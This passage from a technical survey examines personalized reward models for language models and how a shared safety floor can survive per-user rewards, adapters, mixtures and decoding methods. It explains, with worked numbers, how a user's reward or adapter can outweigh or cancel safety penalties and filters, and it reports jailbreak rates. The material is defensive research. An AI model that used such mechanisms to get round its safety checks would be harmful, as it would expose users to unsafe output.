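A filter is the easiest construction to add, since it works with any reward and doesn't depend on M. But the user's reward can make the filter's mistakes much more common in the final output. Suppose a policy generates 16 candidate answers to a request, each with a 30% chance of being unsafe. The filter misses 5% of unsafe answers, and one user's reward always scores unsafe answers highest.

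| When the filter runs | User gets an unsafe answer | User gets a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward picks an answer | 21% | Almost never |
| After the reward picks an answer | 5% | 95% |

If the filter runs first, each candidate has a 1.5% chance of being unsafe and getting through, and if any do, one of them will get the highest reward. If the filter runs afterwards, the answer with the highest reward is almost always unsafe and the filter usually blocks it, so the user rarely gets any help. Both results assume that the filter's misses are independent and that it never blocks a safe answer. Adding a penalty to the reward would help in both cases, if the penalty and the filter use classifiers that make different mistakes.

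Bao and colleagues agree that models shouldn't become moral authorities, but they argue against leaving alignment to external policies, oversight and filters, because outside oversight often doesn't start unless the model recognizes a conflict. Relying on a filter alone also has a more practical problem for individualized rewards. Training a policy on a reward that favors unsafe answers will make it produce more of them, which gives the filter more chances to miss one.

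### Weights, mixtures and the floor

Some designs preserve a shared ordering automatically. Suppose a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared dimensions or experts. The gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is then

gap = w₁ gap₁ + w₂ gap₂ + …

If every gap on the right is positive, and the weights are non-negative and not all zero, the total is positive. So if one response scores higher than another on every dimension, it also gets a higher reward for every user. LoRe, variational reward factorization and ordinary mixtures all use non-negative weights.

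However, the usual training doesn't make the dimensions agree. A brevity dimension may score a short harmful answer above a long refusal, and a user with all their weight on brevity gets that ranking. A user can easily end up with such weights, since LoRe's fitting rule put all the weight on brevity after a single choice in the kettle example.

The developer can check each dimension instead of each user. With eight dimensions and 1,000 safety comparisons, checking 8,000 reward gaps covers every current and future user. If some dimensions fail, the developer can subtract the same penalty K from every dimension's score for unsafe answers. Since the weights sum to one, every user's reward for those answers drops by the full K. M is also easy to find, because a weighted average can't be more extreme than its most extreme component.

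PAL bases a user's reward on distance from their ideal point. When its network f is linear, this amounts to blending the prototypes' reward functions, so if every prototype ranks one answer above another, the user's reward does too. When f is nonlinear, that ranking can change because PAL blends the prototypes before applying f. Suppose f squares its input, the prototypes are −1 and 1, the safe answer is at 1, and the unsafe one is at 0. Both prototypes map to 1, so their rewards are higher for the safe answer. A user halfway between them has an ideal point of 0, which maps to 0, so that user's reward is higher for the unsafe answer. Applying f to each prototype before blending avoids this.

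Weights that can be negative don't give this protection. Suppose two dimensions favor the safe answer by 1 and 3, and a user's weights on them are 1 and −0.5. The safe answer then scores 0.5 lower for that user (1 − 1.5 = −0.5), although both dimensions favor it. With only one dimension, a negative weight reverses every ranking. This happened in 13 of the 1,000 user fits by Eldagla and colleagues, but those fits used ordinary preference data, so the figure isn't a rate of safety failures.

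In a mixture, the danger is a safety expert that stands alone. Suppose only that expert applies the penalty K, and it scores safe answers at 0. The other experts' scores lie between −M and M. If the safety expert has weight w, the worst-case gap is

wK − (1 − w) · 2M

With K = 7 and M = 3, the worst-case gap is positive only if w is above 6/13, or about 0.46. With ten equally weighted experts, the safety expert would have a weight of 0.1 and the worst-case gap would be −4.7. At that weight, K would have to exceed 54 for the gap to be positive.

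A router that adapts to the user can shrink the safety expert's weight much further. In the second stage of MiCRo, the training target puts practically all the weight on whichever expert best predicted the user's choice. If a user only compares poems, that will rarely be the safety expert. A prompt-based router could learn to send dangerous requests to the safety expert, but it would have to recognize them reliably. Subtracting the penalty from the mixture's score avoids both problems.

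### Adapters, embeddings and latent variables

The other designs pass information about the user through a neural network, so no simple condition on the weights guarantees the ordering. A per-user adapter can change any score, and so can a user embedding, a written profile or a latent variable. They can keep the floor if the developer limits the personal part:

r(x, y, u) = s(x, y) + M · tanh(q(x, y, u)/M)

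Here s is a frozen shared reward and q is the personal score, which can come from any of the designs. The personal term can raise or lower an answer's reward by at most M, so if a safe answer scores more than 2M higher than an unsafe one under s, it ranks higher for every user. The developer can check this gap by using s alone to score the safety floor's comparisons, and add a shared penalty where the gap is too small.

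If q comes from an adapted copy of the shared model, the system has to compute s without the user's adapter. Otherwise the adapter changes s too, and the limit no longer holds. Leaving the adapter out of s usually means running the model twice for each answer. With embeddings and latent variables, the system must also compute s without the user's vector.

The limit has to apply to the reward score, not just to the latent variable z. Even if a user's z stays within three standard deviations of the average, the decoder can still turn a small change in z into a large change in the score.

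### Learning safety from users who share it

So far the developer has supplied the penalty. Lin and Brown study whether it can come from ordinary choices, when users have different goals but all avoid the same dangers. Their agents act over many steps, and each unsafe action costs K. For sequences of L steps, they prove that everyone prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one if

K > 2LM

The same reasoning applies, but the personal part can favor the unsafe sequence by up to 2M at each step, so over L steps K must exceed 2LM. With L = 1, this is the earlier condition, K > 2M. For a 20-turn conversation with M = 3, K must exceed 120 if a chatbot scores each turn separately, but only 6 if it scores the whole conversation once.

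If the condition holds, a single pooled reward trained on unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one. Lin and Brown extend this result to latent-variable rewards. All users' comparisons agree about safety, so however the encoder groups users into types, the reward learned for each type also ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one. Latent-variable rewards otherwise have no safety guarantee, but this one requires unlimited data and users who all put safety first. It therefore doesn't cover users who want something unsafe, who are the main reason to have a floor.

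In their experiments, Lin and Brown used K = 10, because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore. In one task, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. With goal rewards of up to 1 and comparisons of 16-step sequences, the theorem's condition would require K to exceed 32. The learned reward still scored safe sequences higher than unsafe ones in the two tasks where they examined it. The condition covers the worst case, which may rarely occur.

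### When one group supplies most of the comparisons

A developer might reuse the pooled reward as a safety term for a new task, or for a new user, by maximizing

(1 − ω) · new reward + ω · pooled reward

But the pooled reward also contains the crowd's goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled reward ranks all sequences as that group does. The required share depends on how many other sequences the group ranks between the two in each disputed pair. If there are 100 possible sequences and the group ranks at least 50 between the two in every disputed pair, the required share is 66%.

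In a test of this, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The pooled reward still ranked safe behavior above unsafe, but it scored the majority's goals too highly. With ω = 0.1, the agents often achieved the new goals by unsafe means. With ω = 0.9, they stayed safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's.

Their alternative restricts the agent's behavior instead of adding rewards:

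1. An encoder like the one in Variational Preference Learning infers types of user from their choices.
2. Training produces a skill for each type, meaning a policy that acts as those users would want.
3. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step, and maximizes only the new task's reward.

If every skill avoids unsafe actions, so does any combination of them. Real skills are imperfect, so Lin and Brown also bound the expected number of violations. If each skill falls short of the best possible reward by at most δ, and a run uses m skills in turn, the bound is mδ/K. With ten skills, δ = 0.5 and K = 10, the bound is half a violation per run.

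The table gives averages over six simulated control tasks with equal amounts of data from each group. A task reward of 1 matches an agent trained with the true safety penalty, and a violation score of 1 matches an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| True safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
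| New reward and pooled reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, trained through a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, trained directly on choices | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed 97% to 98% of the violations and kept most of the task reward. They were also much less sensitive to imbalance, with average reward and violation scores changing by at most 0.02 when one group supplied most of the data. Averaged over ten values of ω, the weighted combination's reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45. These averages include poor choices of ω, so they understate how well a tuned combination would perform.

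The third row may be the most useful result for a developer with a written safety floor. Comparisons about safety alone were enough for a simple added reward to match the true penalty. The skill method is mainly useful when such comparisons aren't available.

### A small test with language

Lin and Brown also ran a small language experiment. Its only request is to talk about a kind of pet, and the answers are about birds, dogs or cats. Some answers have a harmful statement added, such as encouragement of animal abuse. Two users supply the comparisons, one 80% and the other 20%. They rank the animals in opposite orders, but both always prefer a safe answer to a harmful one. The new tasks use rankings that neither user has, and the task reward doesn't account for harm.

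| Method | Task reward | Harmful answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.95 | 24% |
| Pooled reward added with ω = 0.25 | 0.94 | 22% |
| Skill-based method | 0.75 | 0% |

The drop to 0.75 leaves task reward about as high as a safe method could get. Half of the test pairs contain a harmful answer. In roughly half of those, the harmful answer is about the higher-ranked animal, so choosing the safe answer gets no task reward. A safe method can therefore score at most about 75% across all pairs. Giving the pooled reward a weight of 0.75 avoided harmful answers but lowered task reward more than the skills did.

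The test is easy in one respect, because the harm is an obvious addition to an otherwise normal sentence. All the preferences in both sets of experiments are simulated, and Lin and Brown leave open whether real people's choices contain such a clear shared standard. In their other tests, randomly flipping choices made the agents less safe but barely affected their task reward, so a developer who watches only preference accuracy could miss the damage. The agents were also less safe when each user's set of comparisons was smaller, even with the same total amount of data. With few comparisons, the encoder can treat the less dangerous of two unsafe options as something the user wants.

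People may also agree about what is harmful but tolerate different amounts of it. Lin and Brown note that the only limit everyone shares is then the most permissive person's. A floor learned from many people could therefore be too weak for almost all of them, which is another reason to write the list by hand.

### Putting safety in its own adapter

A developer can also keep safety separate inside the model. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters only on harmful requests paired with safe responses. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

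| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

The adapter blocked almost as many attacks as retraining all the weights on safety data, and it avoided the collapse in general ability that retraining caused. The loss was larger on Mistral 7B, where the knowledge score fell from 56.8 to 53.4. Developers can also add adapters as they discover new attacks. After three rounds of this on Llama, the jailbreak rate was 1.5%.

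Mou and colleagues explain the result geometrically. They compare the eight input directions to which the safety change responds most strongly with the eight main ones of the original weights. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full retraining, so they conclude that the adapter works in a nearly separate subspace. However, chance partly explains the low value, since the largest similarity among 64 pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.04. The comparison also leaves out thousands of other directions in the original weights.

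It is tempting to give safety one adapter and each user another, and to assume that they won't interfere. Mou and colleagues didn't test that. With both in place, a layer's output changes by

BₛWₛh + BᵤWᵤh

where s marks the safety adapter and u the user's. Even if Wₛ and Wᵤ respond to completely separate directions, the same input h can contain both. If Bᵤ then points the opposite way from Bₛ, the user's adapter cancels the safety change. Forcing Bᵤ to be orthogonal to Bₛ prevents this within the layer, but later layers can still mix the two. The experiments also used models that write answers, not reward models.

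*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates safety in a way that resembles user embeddings. It leaves the model frozen, learns up to five vectors for each safety rule, and places them before the prompt when the rule applies. With these vectors, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least 99.8% of the requests that the active rules covered and 2% to 4% of those they didn't. With written instructions instead, it refused 77% of the covered requests under one rule and only 45% under four. The rules concern subjects such as alcohol and betting, and a deployer can switch them on for some groups, such as minors. A shared floor would need its vectors switched on for everyone. If a user's own vectors are placed beside them, the model processes both together, so they can interfere with each other as two adapters can.

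Separate adapters and vectors make the floor easier to update and retest. To guarantee the floor, the developer can use the safety component only to compute s or h, in a pass with no information about the user, and then add the bounded personal score.

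## Turning individual rewards into individual behaviour

A reward function only ranks answers, so the developer has to decide how each user's reward will influence the model that writes them. There are five main ways to do this.

| Method | Training runs | Stored for each user | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per user | One per user | An adapter or a whole model | Loading that user's weights |
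| One policy that takes the user as input | One | An embedding, a profile or past choices | Reading the extra input |
| Merged policies | One per preference | A list of weights | Merging the policies, or running all of them |
| Best of n | None | The user's part of the reward | Writing and scoring n answers |
| Guided decoding | None | The user's part of the reward | Scoring several possible tokens at every step |

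### Training the policy

Training a policy for each user has the same drawbacks as training a reward adapter for each. Rezk and colleagues consider per-user policy training infeasible at scale, because reinforcement learning can be unstable and takes orders of magnitude more compute than applying the reward at inference time.

A single policy can serve everyone if it receives information about each user along with the prompt. During training, each answer is scored with the reward function of the user it was written for, so the policy learns to write differently for different people. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts a written persona in the prompt during and after training. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) trains a model to read a user's whole conversation history and rewards answers that reflect the preferences in it. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model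 to infer a user's reward function from a few labeled preferences.

Merging combines policies that were each trained for one preference by averaging their parameters. If a developer has one policy for brevity and another for formality, and a user weights brevity at 0.8 and formality at 0.2, the developer averages the two policies' parameters in those proportions. This takes one training run per preference, however many users there are, but the developer has to know the preferences in advance.

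Averaging a neural network's parameters doesn't average its behavior, so the merged policy may not be the best one for the user's weighted reward. Multiplying the policies' probabilities does give the best one. Each trained policy equals the starting policy π₀ times exp(r/β), apart from rescaling, so

π₁^0.8 · π₂^0.2 ∝ π₀ · exp((0.8 r₁ + 0.2 r₂)/β)

As with weighted rewards, non-negative weights preserve any ordering that both policies share. However, the system has to run every policy for each answer and combine them one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole answers.

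### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates n answers, the user's reward function scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer can be a trained reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge (*FleetPilot*, 2026).

This example uses the earlier question about returning a faulty kettle, with n = 4 and the same two users. The first user gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and formality 0.2, and the second user's weights are the reverse.

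| Answer | Brevity | Formality | First user's reward | Second user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, casual | 2 | 0 | **1.6** | 0.4 |
| B: long, formal | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | **2.4** |
| C: medium, fairly formal | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| D: long, casual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first user gets answer A and the second gets B. If the policy had generated only C and D, both users would have got C, however accurate their rewards were. If the policy generates a kind of answer 1% of the time, that kind has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 47% chance among 64. Best-of-n therefore works poorly for users who prefer answers the policy rarely generates.

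Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, timed how long it took to generate and score answers on one GPU. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 64 short answers in 0.65 seconds, and reward models with about 8 billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on average to score them. Generating long answers took about 11 seconds. Their own scorer is a small network that uses the generator's internal activations instead of processing the text again. It scored all 64 answers in 0.1 milliseconds, plus 0.13 seconds if the system hadn't saved those activations.

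### Guiding each token

Guided decoding applies the reward while the policy is writing. At each step, the system takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ · r(token, u)

Here π is the policy's probability for the token, r is the user's reward for the text so far plus that token, and λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose the kettle's owner wants an email to the shop, and the policy gives "Hi" a probability of 0.6 (logarithm −0.5) and "Dear" 0.1 (logarithm −2.3). If a user's reward is 0 for "Hi" and 2 for "Dear", then with λ = 1 the totals are −0.5 for "Hi" and −0.3 for "Dear", so the email begins with "Dear". For a user whose reward is 0 for both, it begins with "Hi".

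The system writes only one answer, but if it scores ten possible tokens at each step, a 300-token answer requires 3,000 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16. However, it can reuse much of the computation from one step to the next.

A more serious difficulty is that reward models are usually trained on complete responses, but guided decoding uses them to score fragments. This also weakens the safety floor. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so a penalty on harm may come too late. Personal scores also add up over tokens, as they did over steps in Lin and Brown's sequences, so a penalty sized for a whole answer can be too small. The developer should therefore also check the finished answer.

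### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues tested whether more accurate personal rewards lead to better guided decoding. They score a complete response y by adding up the quantity that guides each token:

S(x, y, u) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ) + λ · r(yₜ, u)]

Policy accuracy is the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which S is higher for the response the user preferred. It can be low even when the reward is right. Suppose the preferred response's total reward is 2 higher than the other's, but its log probability under the policy is 5 lower because its wording is unusual. With λ = 1, S is 3 lower for the preferred response. Log probabilities are negative, so S also tends to be lower for longer responses.

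The table shows results for new users on TL;DR, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward used for guidance | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.6% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Private scoring network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |

LoRe shows that a personal reward can work well here, but every other reward in the table made the ranking worse than using no reward. This includes the private networks, even though they were more accurate than the pooled reward.

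Across methods, the correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy (Kendall's τ) was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR, depending on the size of the policy, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.08 means that, in a pair of methods, the one with the more accurate reward would also have the more accurate policy about 54% of the time.

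These correlations come from only eight or nine methods, so they are imprecise. The PRISM figures also come from the small test with one comparison per user. The results are good evidence that reward accuracy is an unreliable guide, but they can't establish how weak the relationship is.

### Comparing the output with what people wrote

A system that ranks two existing responses correctly may not write good ones. To test the writing directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. A system learns from about 49 comparisons per researcher, in which the researcher's own title is preferred to one from a paper with a similar abstract. It then writes a title for an abstract, and the test compares this title with the one the researcher wrote.

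The table gives ROUGE-1 scores (word overlap, from 0 to 100) for policies of three sizes and 126 new users. The reward models have half a billion parameters.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy (7B) | Shared words, 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or examples | – | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 31.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
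| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles produced with each matched the researchers' titles equally well at every size. This suggests that neither reward influenced the wording much. Policy accuracy was no better at predicting how well the titles matched. Averaging the pooled reward over tokens gave the highest policy accuracy but some of the worst-matching titles. Across all methods and sizes, the correlation between policy accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.16 and −0.02.

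For policies with 3 billion parameters or more, putting eight of the researcher's own examples in the prompt worked better than any reward. At 7 billion, retrieving the examples closest to the new abstract beat the best reward by almost 3 points. The two smaller policies did better with the pooled reward, probably because they were worse at learning from examples.

But Pref-LaMP tests more than personal style. The preferred and rejected titles belong to different papers, so a reward model can often tell them apart by subject, which would explain the pooled reward's 85%. Retrieved examples may also help by supplying technical terms the researcher uses often. Retrieving another researcher's titles on the same subject instead would show how much of the gain comes from personal style.

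### When a reward model judges its own output

Earlier studies of guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the writing and to evaluate the result. Rezk and colleagues show that this is misleading. At 3 billion parameters, the reward from GenARM, a non-personalized method that trains a reward to score individual tokens, scored the titles it guided above unguided ones in 100% of cases. Yet the guided titles shared fewer words with the researchers' titles (43.3 against 44.9). The pooled reward scored its guided titles higher in 99.9% of cases, but they matched the researchers' titles only 0.3 points better than unguided ones did. The highest rate for a personal reward was 97%, from a version of LoRe whose titles matched worse than unguided ones at every model size.

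This procedure almost inevitably produces high win rates, because the system chose the answer for its high score. Even if a reward model gave completely random scores, the best of 16 answers would outscore a new answer 94% of the time (16 out of 17). A developer therefore needs a judge that had no part in producing the answer, preferably the user.

The gap between ranking responses and writing them also appears with ordinary reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between their accuracy and policy performance, and that models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

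*Personalized RewardBench* reports a closer link between reward models' accuracy on its own comparisons and the quality of the answers they lead to. It used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train policies, then had a larger model judge the answers by each user's true criteria. The paper calls the correlation strong, but the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for trained policies. With six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper points out that each model's accuracy comes from hundreds of comparisons. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on six models.

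### Whether the result holds beyond guided decoding

For models of 3 billion parameters or more, Rezk and colleagues recommend putting examples in the prompt rather than using published personal rewards. Their evidence covers reward models of at most half a billion parameters, policies of up to 7 billion, and one kind of guided decoding. Their only direct test of writing uses paper titles. They left out best-of-n because they considered it too slow, and they didn't use the personal rewards to train policies with reinforcement learning.

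Ma and colleagues fill part of this gap by testing best-of-64, which generates 64 candidates and selects one, on nine datasets that include headlines, tweets, answers to questions and product recommendations. The prompt always contains the user's profile or relevant past items. To set an upper limit on the word overlap any selector could achieve, they picked the candidate that shared the most words with a reference text. The best of four general reward models achieved 2% to 23% of the possible gain on six datasets and none on the three question-answering ones. A small scorer they trained on word overlap outperformed all four on every dataset.

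The upper limit is inflated because some of the 64 candidates will match the reference better by luck. The same candidate scored best on another measure of word overlap in only 12% to 37% of cases. The reference answers for the question-answering datasets come from *Personalized RewardBench* and were written by Gemini 3 Flash, so those results are weak evidence about matching a person's own writing.

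Compared with personal reward methods on three recommendation datasets, the small scorer did better than PAL, PReF and LoRe, about as well as VPL, and slightly worse than Group Preference Optimization. Ma and colleagues then gave each trained method another user's fitted parameters or examples. This swap changed ROUGE-L, a related overlap score from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008, while the methods differed from one another by up to 0.02. The selectors had learned which candidates tend to resemble users' writing, but hardly anything about individual users.

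Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the profile in the prompt had already personalized all the candidates. Alternatively, the personal rewards may have had too little data, since each user supplied at most eight past interactions. Either way, best-of-n with a personal reward should be compared with best-of-n using the same prompt and a shared reward. Comparing it with an unpersonalized answer would credit the reward with gains that came from the prompt.

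Their version of guided decoding changes tokens only when the generator is uncertain. On seven of the nine datasets, it did about as well as using their scorer to pick the best of one to four answers. The method takes little compute, but this result supports the view that guided decoding achieves only a small part of what selection can.

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) also found that prompts containing a user's most relevant past items were the strongest baselines. They were clearly best on a task that required predicting a number. Past items show exactly how a person uses a rating scale, for example, which a written persona loses.

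### Reinforcement learning with personal rewards

Training a policy could succeed where guided decoding fails, because the policy learns from scores for complete answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

GRPO compares answers only with each other, which can hide progress. Suppose answers for one type of user have averaged a score of 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and four new answers score 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. GRPO discourages the first as strongly as it encourages the last (advantages of −1.4 and +1.4), although all four are better than usual. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer with the past scores of users who share the same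 preferences, so all four would get advantages of +0.9 to +1.1.

*From Correctness to Preference* applies a related idea to agents that use tools. It scores each attempt for general quality and for fit with the user, then scales the two scores and adds them. The fit score uses that user's history, so if every attempt falls far below what the user normally gets, training discourages all of them. Like other weighted sums, the sum doesn't by itself protect the safety floor.

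The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system, using a 4-billion-parameter model on ETAPP, a test for personal assistants.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 |
| Without the learned model of users' preferences | 0.760 |
| GRPO in place of the new training method | 0.723 |
| Without any personal reward | 0.721 |
| Without the general quality reward | 0.720 |
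| Without memory of useful past behavior | 0.701 |

The personal reward clearly helped, but most of its benefit came from a language model's judgement of how well each attempt suited the user. The learned preference model added only 0.01 to the score. Removing either half of that model lowered the score to about 0.72, a larger drop than removing the whole model caused, so a badly built personal reward may be worse than none. Memory, which supplies information through the prompt, made the largest difference.

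In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 experts gave the system the highest average score, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. But the experts were judging on behalf of the benchmark's users, and the commercial models in the comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old by 2026. In a separate test environment built from merchant data on a large Chinese e-commerce platform, an 8-billion-parameter version of the system scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o led by 3.9 to 3.1 on fit with the merchant's profile, the most personal of the measures.

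### Personalization in everyday assistants

Consumer assistants already offer personalization through text. ChatGPT, for example, lets users write standing instructions, choose a style of reply and keep memories from earlier conversations. These features can work with one shared model, like the persona prompt in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, where the model is instructed to put the current request first and follow the persona when appropriate. Their presence doesn't show whether a developer also fits a reward to each user, because a personal reward could select answers behind the same interface.

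Users can correct instructions and saved memories, as they can written profiles. Instructions and memories still need a safety floor, because the harmless memories in Guo and colleagues' experiments weakened safety even without a personal reward.
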